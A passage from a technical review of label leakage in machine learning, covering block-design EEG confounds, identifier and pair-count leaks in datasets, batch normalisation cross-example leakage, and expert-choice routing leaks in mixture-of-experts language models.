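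With so many trials, 5.1% is far too high to be luck, so EEG does contain a little information about a picture's class, but 5.1% is far below 82.9% or even 48.8%. The researchers write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock", and that in any design where the class depends on the time, a classifier can use the time instead.

The experiment addresses some of Palazzo and colleagues' objections. The volunteer took breaks, though typically only after about three 20-minute runs. In all 100 runs, the averaged signal showed a clear response when pictures appeared, so he was looking at them, but that doesn't prove he paid attention to what they showed. In a pilot with the rapid 2017 presentation, he had complained that attending to the pictures was hard and tedious, which gives the worry about boredom some support. The final version showed each picture for two seconds, with a one-second pause between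 pictures. One volunteer also isn't enough to show how much EEG reveals in general.

Recording the training and test data in separate runs doesn't always solve the problem either. In the 2022 comment, Ahmed and colleagues trained on one block-design run and tested on another with the same order of classes. A support vector machine scored 40.5% on one volunteer's unfiltered signals, although its scores for the others were lower and in one case at chance. When the order of classes differed between the runs, its accuracy was at or near chance. People apparently go through similar changes each time a recording starts, so the time since the start can also reveal the label if the order of classes is the same.

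### New tests of the original recordings

The critics' recordings may have had more drift than the original ones, so the best evidence comes from the original data. In July 2026, *Align and Fuse* reported that a network trained on the first 40 pictures of each block and tested on the last five reached 42.15% accuracy, compared with 63.46% with a random split. The 21-point drop shows how much a network gains when training trials surround the test trials. The remaining 42% may also partly reflect drift, because the test pictures appeared only about three to five seconds after the last training picture of the same block.

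Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroStream*, trained a network that reached 71% on a standard random split of the 40 classes in the 55–95 Hz band, which Palazzo and colleagues considered trustworthy. They then relabelled a fifth of the data with ten broader categories, such as the theme or dominant colour of a picture, so that each label covered several blocks. Accuracy was 54%, compared with 18.1% for always naming the most common category. When they also kept all the blocks of the tested classes out of the training data, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 22.9% for always naming the most common category. The best of their three networks reached 28.3% on unfiltered signals, so the signals may still carry a little information about the pictures. However, the researchers chose when to stop training using the same test data, which inflates the result.

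In their most revealing test, they withheld one volunteer's recording for each class and trained the network on those of the other five. The network had therefore been trained on every class and every person, but not on the tested combinations. It got less than 1% right, which is worse than guessing. This makes sense if the network had learned to recognise a person together with a block. Given a new recording from volunteer 3, it would choose among the classes it had seen from volunteer 3, which never included the correct one.

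This also weakens the argument for pooling. When the researchers plotted their network's features for four classes it hadn't trained on, each class split into six clusters, one per volunteer. A flexible network can evidently store six separate signatures for each class without finding what people have in common.

Abdelmagid and colleagues don't reject block designs altogether. They regard the expectation of seeing another piano as a real mental state related to the class, though it isn't a response to the picture on the screen. They suggest using many short blocks, with each class returning several times.

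The evidence now fairly clearly favours the critics. Both sides agree that drift inflated the original 82.9%. The later scores of 50–70% on filtered signals probably also come mostly from recognising the block. A small part may come from the pictures, but we can't tell how small from the original recordings, because each volunteer saw each class in only one block. If people respond to pictures in very personal ways, a network would also fail all the strict tests. Only new recordings can separate these two explanations, with the classes shown in random order or each class repeated in several blocks at different times.

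Researchers still group pictures by class, the practice that caused the trouble. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024) did so in *EEG-ImageNet* to reduce the mental effort for the 16 people they recorded viewing 80 classes of pictures. They knew about the dispute, so they trained on the first 30 pictures of each block and tested on the last 20. Accuracy was clearly higher for the first few test pictures than for later ones, as one would expect if it depends on closeness in time to the training data. They acknowledge that their precautions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

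### How common the problem is in brain recordings

The same pattern appears in studies that use EEG to identify which letter a person is writing. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies. When all the samples of a letter were recorded together, classifiers most often confused that letter with those recorded just before or after it, whereas a classifier that read hand movements would confuse letters with similar shapes. Ravishankar and colleagues warn that no preprocessing can fix such data, because some trace of when each sample was recorded nearly always remains. In their own recordings, which mixed four letters together, the best network averaged 41.3%, with chance at 25%.

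Sometimes the label stays the same for a whole trial. In research on auditory attention, a volunteer listens to one of several competing voices, and a classifier predicts from the EEG which side the volunteer is attending to. If researchers train on the first part of each trial and test on the last, the classifier can get the label right just by recognising the trial. *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that in one data set, the EEG showed no connection in time with the audio, yet classifiers tested this way still scored up to 86.0%.

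In medical data, all samples from one person usually have the same label. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, published in September 2026, examined the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. The researchers cut recordings from 121 and 149 people, respectively, into thousands of overlapping windows. When they split the windows at random between training and testing, balanced accuracy was above 92% for both conditions. (Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so guessing between two classes scores 50%.) It was only about 61% for ADHD and 56% for Parkinson's disease when the people in the test set were not in the training set. The high scores under the random split came mostly from recognising people whose labelled windows were in the training data.

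Random order doesn't protect against every form of this problem. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, studied a popular data set in which ten people saw the same 72 pictures 72 times each. Researchers had trained and tested their classifiers on responses to the same pictures, so a classifier could learn to recognise the individual picture instead of its category. This inflated accuracy by an estimated 4.5–7.4%, and more for the better models. Classifiers trained and tested this way could also "decode" meaningless, invented categories. The problem appears to affect 18 of the 19 papers they reviewed, although two of those only slightly.

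Splitting the data without regard to blocks can distort some methods' scores more than others, and so change which method looks best. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, a 2025 study of classifiers that estimate mental workload, found that the more flexible classifiers tended to win when the split ignored the blocks, but were no better, or even worse, when it respected them. A benchmark with this flaw can therefore lead a whole field to favour the wrong methods.

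The effect isn't always large. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) tested ten models on many data sets from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Keeping the training and test trials apart in time lowered mean accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, or 0.3 points when the two most affected tasks were excluded. The ranking of the best models hardly changed. Drift seriously distorts results only when it correlates with the labels. Researchers can't know in advance whether it will, so it is sensible to split the data by block, session or person, as *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends.

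### Identifiers, pair counts and answer positions

Labels can also leak through the way a data set is numbered and sampled, with no sensor involved. The file names of the gas recordings, for example, contain the recording time. Sessions with different gases rarely overlapped, so a program could identify most of the gases from the file names alone.

The best-known identifier leak comes from the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest in which entrants had to find breast cancer in X-ray images using 117 measurements of each suspicious region. The data also included a patient number, which should have been unrelated to whether the patient had cancer. The winners, Claudia Perlich and colleagues at IBM, noticed that the numbers fell into a few separate ranges with very different cancer rates. About 36% of the roughly 250 patients with the lowest numbers had cancer, compared with 1–2% of nearly all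 the others. The organisers had probably merged patients from several sources, such as a screening programme and a hospital that treated known cases.

The training data had about 1,700 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. From these figures, we can calculate that a rule that ignores the X-rays and flags every patient in the lowest range of patient numbers finds about three-quarters of the patients with cancer and wrongly flags about one in ten healthy patients. The rule worked in the contest because the test patients came from the same sources, but it would be worthless in a clinic that numbers its patients differently. Deleting the numbers may not be enough. If the sources used different equipment, a model could recognise each source from the images, as the pneumonia model recognised hospitals.

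In a dataset of pairs, how often an item appears can reveal the label. The question-and-answer site Quora released about 400,000 pairs of questions, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Its original sample contained too many duplicates, so the company added pairs of different questions from other sources. As a result, the duplicates and non-duplicates came from different sampling procedures. A pair is more likely to be a duplicate if it contains a question that appears in many pairs, or if both of its questions are also paired with the same third question.

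Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, trained a classifier on such counts alone, without the text of the questions. It was right about 80% of the time on a test set where guessing gets 50%. A recurrent network given the text of both questions scored only a few points higher. This doesn't show that the network used the counts, since its input was the text and not the whole list of pairs. But a network can learn which questions occur often and treat their wording as a sign of a duplicate. On a live site, where a new question hasn't appeared in any pair, the counts are useless. Zhang and colleagues found significant bias of this kind in four of the six data sets they examined.

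The simplest leak occurs when a file stores the answers in a fixed place. If the rows are sorted by label, the row number reveals the label. Some multiple-choice datasets instead list the correct answer in the same position in every row. The widely used version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, lists the correct answer first in its single-answer questions, so a program that always picks the first answer scores 100% on them.

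A file that always lists the correct answer first is harmless as long as the testing software shuffles the answers, or scores each one separately without showing the model the list. It leaks the label if the file is turned directly into lettered questions. A model trained on those questions can learn to answer "A" every time, which will get full marks on a test set from the same file but only about 25% on questions with four answers in random order. Always picking the most common position is therefore a useful baseline for any multiple-choice test, and it is quick to compute. Language models can also favour particular positions in a prompt when the file is balanced, but that has other causes.

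## How does batch normalisation let a model use the other examples in its batch?

The leaks in the brain recordings and the breast cancer data existed before training began. Batch normalisation can create a leak during training, even when the data is clean, because it makes the network's output for each example depend on the other examples in the batch. If those other examples contain information about the example's label, the network can learn to use it.

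Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy proposed batch normalisation in 2015 to make training faster and more stable. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) write that nearly all the leading convolutional networks, the standard type for images, have included it since. They also review its side effects, which they think many practitioners don't know about.

### How much one example affects another

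A network computes many values for each photograph. Take one of them, and write $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ for that value across the $N$ photographs of a batch. Batch normalisation replaces each $x_i$ with

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\mu_B$ is the batch mean and $\sigma_B$ the batch standard deviation. (In practice, the software also adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and then rescales and shifts the results by two learned numbers. In image networks, the mean and standard deviation cover every position in every photograph.)

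Suppose a photograph has the value 6. If the other three photographs in its batch have the values 2, 2 and 6, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2, and batch normalisation turns the 6 into +1. If they have the values 10, 10 and 6, the mean is 8, the standard deviation is still 2, and the same 6 becomes −1.

To find the influence of a single neighbour, raise $x_j$ slightly, for some $j \neq i$, and see what happens to $y_i$. The mean rises by $1/N$ for each unit of $x_j$. The standard deviation changes at the rate

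$$\frac{\partial \sigma_B}{\partial x_j} = \frac{x_j - \mu_B}{N\sigma_B} = \frac{y_j}{N},$$

so it grows if $x_j$ was above the mean and shrinks if $x_j$ was below it. Putting both into the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{N\sigma_B} - \frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{y_j}{N} = -\frac{1 + y_i y_j}{N\sigma_B}.$$

For example, if $\sigma_B = 1$ and both photographs are one standard deviation above the mean, the derivative is about −0.06 in a batch of 32 and −0.008 in a batch of 256. The effect of each neighbour shrinks as the batch grows because each example has a weight of only $1/N$ in the mean and the variance.

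Large batches aren't necessarily safe, because the effects of the other examples can add up. If those examples change independently, their effects partly cancel, and the total shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$. If they all rise by one unit together, the effects add up to $-(N-1-y_i^2)/(N\sigma_B)$, which approaches $-1/\sigma_B$ rather than zero as the batch grows. A large batch therefore dilutes the peculiarities of individual examples but not a property that most of them share. A deep network also has dozens of these layers, each normalising hundreds of values, so fairly detailed information about the batch can pass between examples.

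During training, backpropagation passes through the same normalisation formula. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) derives the full matrix of the formula's derivatives and shows that an error on one unusual example also changes the weights in directions that depend on the inputs of the other examples in the batch.

In ordinary use, the model may receive a single photograph rather than a batch. The layer therefore switches to population statistics, usually running averages of the batch means and variances from training. The output then depends on that photograph alone, so the network can no longer use anything it learned to infer from the other examples in a batch.

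### Two images of every class

*Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) tested what a network learns when its batches follow a pattern. Such batches occur in metric learning, where a network learns to give similar descriptions to pictures of the same thing and so needs several pictures of the same thing in each batch. Ioffe filled every batch of 32 with two ImageNet photographs from each of 16 randomly chosen classes, so every photograph had a partner with the same label.

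A network trained on random batches classified 78.3% of the validation images correctly. Training on paired batches reduced accuracy to 67%, and even on the training images it was only 72.8%. Ioffe suspected that the network had learned to label images that come in pairs. When the test images also came in pairs and the layers used the test batch's own statistics, accuracy rose to 76.5%.

That test changed both the pairing and the source of the statistics, so the network might have done just as well on any batch normalised with its own statistics. Wu and Johnson repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, and added a test on random batches normalised this way. The network did well on test batches of 16 classes with two images each, but badly on the random batches and with population statistics. It was therefore relying on each image's partner from the same class.

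Ioffe tried two remedies, one of which was to split each batch into halves of 16, with one image of every pair in each half, and normalise the halves separately. This raised accuracy to 77.4%. Wu and Johnson recommend the same solution, usually called ghost batch normalisation, which normalises parts of a batch separately but still averages the gradient over the whole batch.

Ioffe's other remedy, Batch Renormalization, uses the identity

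$$\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\cdot r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}, \quad d = \frac{\mu_B-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running averages. Multiplying by $r$ and adding $d$ turns the batch-normalised value into the one the network will compute in use, which no longer depends on the partner. Training treats $r$ and $d$ as constants when it computes the gradient, and keeps both within limits that it relaxes gradually. (Using the running averages directly from the start makes the weights grow without bound.) With this change, paired batches gave 78.5%, as good as random ones. The comparison in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) used harsher batches, with 128 images from only four classes. There, a well-tuned ghost version worked as well as Batch Renormalization.

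### One image of every class

In *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, Hajaj and Gillies (2018) trained a 44-layer network on batches that contained exactly one image of each class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 3.9% of test images when given them one at a time, the same as a network trained on random batches. When the test batches also had one image per class, it misclassified 0.69%.

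They then took a batch of ten easily recognised images and replaced one at a time with a difficult image, which the network had misclassified on its own. Each time, the network assigned the difficult image to the class now missing from the batch. An easy image kept its correct label no matter which one it replaced. The network had learned to classify by elimination, but it did so only when the image itself wasn't clear enough.

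Elimination helps less when there are more classes. In subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes, balanced test batches reduced the error rate by 81%, 54% and 33% respectively. The number of difficult images per batch explains most of this. With 10 classes and an error rate of about 6%, a batch rarely contains more than one difficult image, so only one class is left for it once the others are classified. With 100 classes and an error rate of about 10%, a typical batch has ten difficult images to match to ten remaining classes.

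The 0.69% is not a useful measure of image recognition, because building such test batches requires knowing the labels. But the network did no worse than usual on single images, whereas Ioffe's lost 11 points. A likely reason is that every balanced batch has the same mix of classes, which keeps its statistics close to the population's, while a batch with only 16 of 1,000 classes has a different mix each time. A network can evidently learn to use its batch without this showing in an ordinary test.

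Batches with only one class are the opposite extreme. In *Revisit Batch Normalization* (2018), batches of 64 handwritten digits with one label per batch led to a very high test loss, because the statistics of each batch were far from those of the whole data set. Subtracting the batch mean also removes much of what the images have in common, which presumably includes the features that identify the digit.

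### Regions of the same photograph

Object detectors can produce similar batches without anyone intending it. Mask R-CNN, a well-known detector, first proposes regions of a photograph that may contain an object, often hundreds of them. A second part of the network, the head, then classifies each region and refines its position. If the head includes batch normalisation, the examples in its batch are regions. Training usually runs on several graphics processors (GPUs), each of which normalises its own share of the data. With one photograph per GPU, all the regions in a batch come from the same photograph, and a region that clearly shows a horse is a good clue to what the overlapping regions show.

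Wu and Johnson trained several versions of the detector, always with 16 photographs per step, and averaged three runs of each. The table gives the average precision of the predicted boxes (box AP), on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Normalisation in the head | Photographs per GPU | Statistics at test time | Box AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each GPU separately | 1 | Population | 30.7 |
| Each GPU separately | 1 | Batch | 41.5 |
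| Each GPU separately | 2 | Population | 40.1 |
| Each GPU separately | 2 | Batch | 41.3 |
| Regions shuffled across GPUs | 1 | Population | 41.7 |
| Synchronised across GPUs | any | Population | 41.7 |
| None | 2 | – | 41.1 |

With one photograph per GPU and population statistics, the detector scored more than ten points below the version without normalisation. Using batch statistics at test time recovered the lost points. A detector always receives all the regions of a photograph together, so using their shared statistics isn't leakage.

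The other solution is to keep related regions apart during training. Shuffling sends each region to a random GPU before the head and returns the results to the right photograph afterwards. In synchronised batch normalisation, the GPUs exchange their statistics, so they all use the same mean and standard deviation, computed from the regions of all 16 photographs. Both methods reached 41.7 with ordinary population statistics. That is 0.6 points better than leaving the layer out, which is a small gain compared with the damage from using the layer carelessly.

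Wu and Johnson attribute the low score to information leaking between regions. This is plausible, but the remedies don't quite prove it, because they also bring the batch statistics closer to the population statistics, and a mismatch between the two can lower the score without any leak. In a different detector, RetinaNet, they normalised features from five image scales separately during training but used one shared set of statistics at test time. Average precision was 34.1, compared with 39.1 when they treated the scales the same way in training and testing. Some of the loss in Mask R-CNN may also come from a mismatch in statistics.

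### Matching two views of an image

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The network receives one view of an image, such as a random crop with altered colours, and has to find another view of the same image among many candidates. This task is meant only to make the network learn useful features, which researchers test afterwards by training a simple classifier on them. A leak between examples is especially damaging here because the matching view goes through the network in the same training step.

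*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019) describes CPC v2, a variant of the method that cuts each image into overlapping patches. The network has to use the patches in one part of an image to pick out a patch further along from among decoys. It encodes each patch separately, so the encoding of one patch shouldn't contain information about another. In large networks, batch normalisation made the features worse for classification. Hénaff and colleagues suggest that the shared statistics linked the patches and gave the network a trivial way to solve the task. They switched to layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread within a single example, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points.

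The same problem appeared with sound. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) trained a network to predict later stretches of a speech recording from earlier ones. Batch normalisation leaked information between the two, which made the task trivial and training unstable. The researchers fixed this by switching to a kind of normalisation that doesn't share statistics across the recording.

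*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence. Its method, MoCo, encodes one view of each image as a query and another as a key. The network has to match each query to its own key, with keys from earlier batches as the wrong answers. The researchers trained on 256 images per step with eight GPUs, so each GPU normalised 32 images at a time. Without a precaution, a query and its key would share a GPU with views of the same 31 other images, so their batch statistics would be very similar, while the older keys came from other images with different statistics. He and colleagues think these statistics served as a "signature" of the group. A network that compares signatures can find the right key without learning anything about what the image shows.

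When they trained this way, accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, but the features soon became worse at telling ImageNet classes apart. Their remedy, shuffled batch normalisation, distributes the keys randomly among the GPUs, encodes them, and then puts them back in order. The queries aren't shuffled, so a query and its key are normalised in different groups and their batch statistics no longer match. Comparing training with and without shuffling is more convincing than the comparison in CPC v2, because shuffling changes only the grouping, whereas a new type of layer might help for other reasons.

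*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) instead computes the mean and variance over all devices. Its wrong answers come from the current batch, so with shared statistics every candidate has the same signature. Synchronising the statistics would presumably protect MoCo less well, because MoCo's wrong answers come from earlier batches and would still have different signatures. Some later methods use running averages when encoding the keys, which also keeps the current batch's statistics out of the keys.

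### Sharing information between test images

In few-shot classification, a network has only a few labelled examples of each new class. Statistics from the training classes may not suit the new classes, so researchers often normalised the test images with statistics from the test batch. The prediction for one image can then depend on the other test images in the batch. A method that uses other test inputs this way is called transductive.

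Nichol and colleagues (2018) measured the difference for their method, Reptile, in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. They tested it on Mini-ImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, with five classes and one labelled example of each. Reptile scored 47.1% when each test image was normalised with only the labelled examples, and 50.0% when the test images were normalised together. The published score for another method, MAML, was 48.7% with the test images normalised together. Reptile therefore scored below MAML in one setting and above it in the other, although both differences are within the margin of error for MAML. There was exactly one test image per class, so the test batches had the same structure as Hajaj and Gillies' balanced batches, and a network could in principle have gained from elimination.

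*TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested MAML on handwritten characters, again with five classes and one labelled example of each. MAML scored 98.4% when it received all the test images at once, but 21.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, when it received them one at a time or one class at a time.

A network that has always normalised a mixed group can fail on a single image simply because the image's statistics are so different, so this result doesn't mean that nearly all of the 98.4% came from the other test images. A better estimate of the advantage is the gap to the best method that treats test images separately, which scored 94.4%. On Mini-ImageNet, the gap was 3.1 points with one labelled example per class and 1.0 with five. These gaps are similar to the gains for Reptile, and large enough to change which of two closely matched methods looks better.

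The method that scored 94.4% is TaskNorm, which Bronskill and colleagues designed for this purpose. It blends the statistics of the labelled examples, which are available in any real use, with those of the single image it is classifying. The image's own statistics count for more when there are few labelled examples, but with more than about 25, the labelled examples usually provide nearly all of the blend. On a larger benchmark of 13 data sets, TaskNorm also did better on average than the version that normalises test images together, so avoiding the leak doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Bronskill and colleagues want researchers to label transductive methods clearly, not to abandon them.

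### Where the layer is still in use

Image networks still commonly use batch normalisation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches it as part of ResNets, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) describes residual networks that contain it. The YOLO family of fast object detectors adopted it in 2017, according to the review *YOLO26* (2025). Doan and colleagues also call it widely used, but they found that it makes networks memorise more mislabelled and unusual examples, and makes it easier to tell whether a particular example was in the training data.

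Batch normalisation has recently become more common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Most researchers in the field had considered the layer useless or unstable. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports significant improvements from applying it appropriately. That depends largely on the choice of statistics, as Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) showed with programs that play Atari games in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One of these programs, C51, learns partly from its own estimates of how well the game will go from the next screen. When those estimates used running averages, adding batch normalisation cut its average score during training to 48% of the score without the layer. When they used the current batch's statistics, adding it raised the score to 154%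 of that baseline. As a program improves, it reaches new parts of the game, but the running averages still reflect the screens it used to see.

Palenicek and colleagues also used batch statistics to choose moves in another program, PQN. PQN plays many games in parallel, so its move in one game depends slightly on the others. Its final score over 26 games was higher than with layer normalisation. But anyone who wants such a program to play a single game has to decide where the statistics should come from, so Palenicek and colleagues argue that a description of an algorithm should specify which statistics to use for every use of the network.

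Language models and most transformers for images use layer normalisation or a close relative instead, so their normalisation layers don't mix examples.

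## Can models without batch normalisation exploit batch composition?

Most current language models normalise each token (a word or a piece of one) separately. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), gives the formula for the usual variant, RMSNorm. If $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ are the numbers that represent one token at some point in the network, the layer computes

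$$y_j = w_j \cdot \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}},$$

where the $w_j$ are learned weights. The sum runs over the token's own values, so the other tokens have no effect. But a batch can still matter, because some loss functions compare its examples with each other and some layers make its tokens compete for processing capacity.

### Rejecting wrong answers by their source

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Search software uses such models to find documents that match a query. Their training is usually contrastive, like MoCo's, and the other items in the batch serve as the wrong answers. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, trained a model on pairs of a query $q_i$ and a matching document $d_i$ with the loss

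$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(-\log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the embeddings of query $i$ and document $j$ are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The value $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right document, given all the documents in the batch.

The network encodes each text separately, so an embedding doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. But the batch determines which distinctions reduce the loss. Suppose it contains four pairs of questions that mean the same thing and four Wikipedia titles with their articles. A model can match questions to documents that end in a question mark, and titles to documents that don't, without using what any of them mean. That leaves four candidates for each query instead of eight, and the loss falls from $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ to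 $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The gradient weights each wrong answer by the probability the model gives it. Once the model gives documents from the other source almost no probability, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and each query has three useful wrong answers instead of seven.

The shortcut lowers the loss more when a batch mixes more sources. Nussbaum and colleagues used 29 data sets and batches of 16,384 pairs. If all 29 were equally common in a mixed batch, a model that recognised only the source could cut the loss from 9.70 to 6.34. That model would be useless for searching Wikipedia, where every document has the same source.

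The remedy is to fill each batch from a single source. Every wrong answer then comes from the same source as the right one, so recognising the source doesn't help the model. Nussbaum and colleagues did this throughout their contrastive training to discourage "source-specific shortcuts". They didn't compare it with mixed batches in their main experiments, so the size of the benefit is unclear. With single-source batches, the loss may also penalise correct matches more often, because two questions from the same forum are more likely to mean the same thing.

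However, some differences between sources are legitimate. For the query "What is the capital of France?", a model that looks for paraphrases should rank another wording of the question higher, while a search engine should rank "Paris is the capital of France" higher. Nussbaum and colleagues add a short prefix to each text to indicate the task, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the style of the source.

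### Experts that choose their tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many weights without using all of them for every token. Under the usual rule, token choice, each token goes to the experts for which it has the highest scores, so many tokens may choose the same expert. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) found in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* that some experts received 20–40% more tokens than they could take.

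They reversed the rule. In expert choice, each expert picks the $k$ tokens with the highest scores, where

$$k = \frac{n \times c}{e}$$

for $n$ tokens in the batch, $e$ experts and an average of $c$ experts per token. Every expert gets exactly the same amount of work. In their experiments, training needed less than half as many steps as with a leading token-choice method to reach the same quality.

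But this rule causes a problem for models that generate text, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Training processes all the positions in a text at once, so the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, have a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. With expert choice, information about later tokens can still reach earlier ones because they compete for the same places.

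Suppose an expert processes the two highest-scoring of four tokens. The first token scores 0.9, the second 0.6 and the fourth 0.2, so the expert processes the second token only if the third scores below 0.6. The network has to predict the third token at the second token's position. Later layers can detect there whether the expert processed the second token, which gives them a clue about the third. Training can adjust the scores to make such clues more informative, but they are unavailable when the model generates text, because the third token doesn't exist yet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that their selection method used future tokens and might not directly suit text generation.

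Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could leak this way. If each token uses $K$ of $N$ experts on average, and $R = K/N$, the assignments in one layer can carry more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With two of 16 experts, that is about 5.6 bits, or 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15. The calculation counts possible assignments, though, and a real network may use few of them to encode the next token. What it does establish is that the channel is wide enough. Real assignments can certainly be informative: Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from the expert selections alone. They were reconstructing a text from its own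 routing, not measuring leakage from later tokens.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the leak in training. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the group from which experts chose tokens. With groups of 512 tokens, the loss was abnormally low, about 10% below the loss with groups of 2,048 or 8,192. In a small group, each token has more influence on which others get a place. When they shuffled tokens between groups before the selection, so that a token no longer competed mainly with its neighbours in the text, the drop largely disappeared. This is good evidence of a leak, because the shuffle changes only which tokens compete.

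Larger groups seem much safer. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models with expert choice and tested them with a fixed score threshold for each expert, which requires no future tokens.

| Tokens competing in training | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 |
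| 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 |

Only the smallest group produced a clear gap. Sun and colleagues attribute it to noise, because the best tokens in a small group are a poor guide to the best tokens overall. A leak would also produce a gap, and the comparison can't distinguish the two causes. But a strong leak should have lowered the training loss, and the smallest group had the highest, so noise is probably the main cause.

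Sun and colleagues then used the thresholds during training as well. Each expert keeps a running average of the score a token needs to get a place, and accepts any token that scores higher. The threshold works like population statistics in batch normalisation, making a token's route independent of the rest of the batch. Because the thresholds are unreliable at first, the first 4,000 steps still use expert choice. In a model with 2.4 billion weights, this method reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.621 for expert choice in large groups and 2.687 for token choice, so avoiding the leak did not increase the loss in this experiment.

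### Routing in current language models

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixture-of-experts designs are now standard in large language models and that token choice is among the most common ways to route. For example, *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) analyses four models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, and treats sending each token to its highest-scoring experts as the standard route. Companies that keep their designs secret may route differently, but expert choice would be risky for a text generator.

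Token choice still connects the tokens in a batch, though more weakly. To spread the work, developers often add a balancing term to the loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form,

$$L_{\text{aux}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of the batch's tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ the average probability the router gives it. This term changes the weights after the batch, not the routes within it, so it can't reveal a later token.

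Wang and colleagues proposed adding a bias to each expert's score instead. The software updates the biases only after each batch, lowering those of overloaded experts and raising the others, because a bias based on the current text would again leak information about later tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was the first model to use this method, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025).

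A stronger link remains if experts have a maximum capacity and the software drops the tokens that don't fit. Whether an expert processes a token then depends on how many other tokens are sent to the same expert. If the software gives earlier tokens priority, later tokens in the same text can't displace them, but with other rules they might. "Dropless" software removes this link by processing every token. In the more than 2,000 training runs of *Slicing and Dicing*, it also gave a small but consistent improvement.

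### Adapting to whatever arrives

Test-time adaptation methods use the batch after training. They adjust a model to new conditions, such as rain on a camera lens, using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The simplest method replaces the population statistics in batch normalisation with those of the incoming batch. Another, TENT, also adjusts the layers' learned scales and shifts to make the predictions more confident. Both implicitly rely on each batch containing a representative mix of classes, but a camera on a motorway may record almost only cars for several minutes.

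*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) tested these methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The images arrived in random order or in an order that tended to group images by class. The table gives error rates for batches of 64.

| Method | Random order | Classes grouped |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Batch statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% |
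| TENT | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

Batch statistics and TENT cut the error by about half when the data came in random order, but made it much worse when classes were grouped. Normalising a batch of mostly ships removes much of what identifies a ship, as with the batches of a single handwritten digit. TENT also raised the error from 12.3% to 39.6% on real driving footage made to look rainy.

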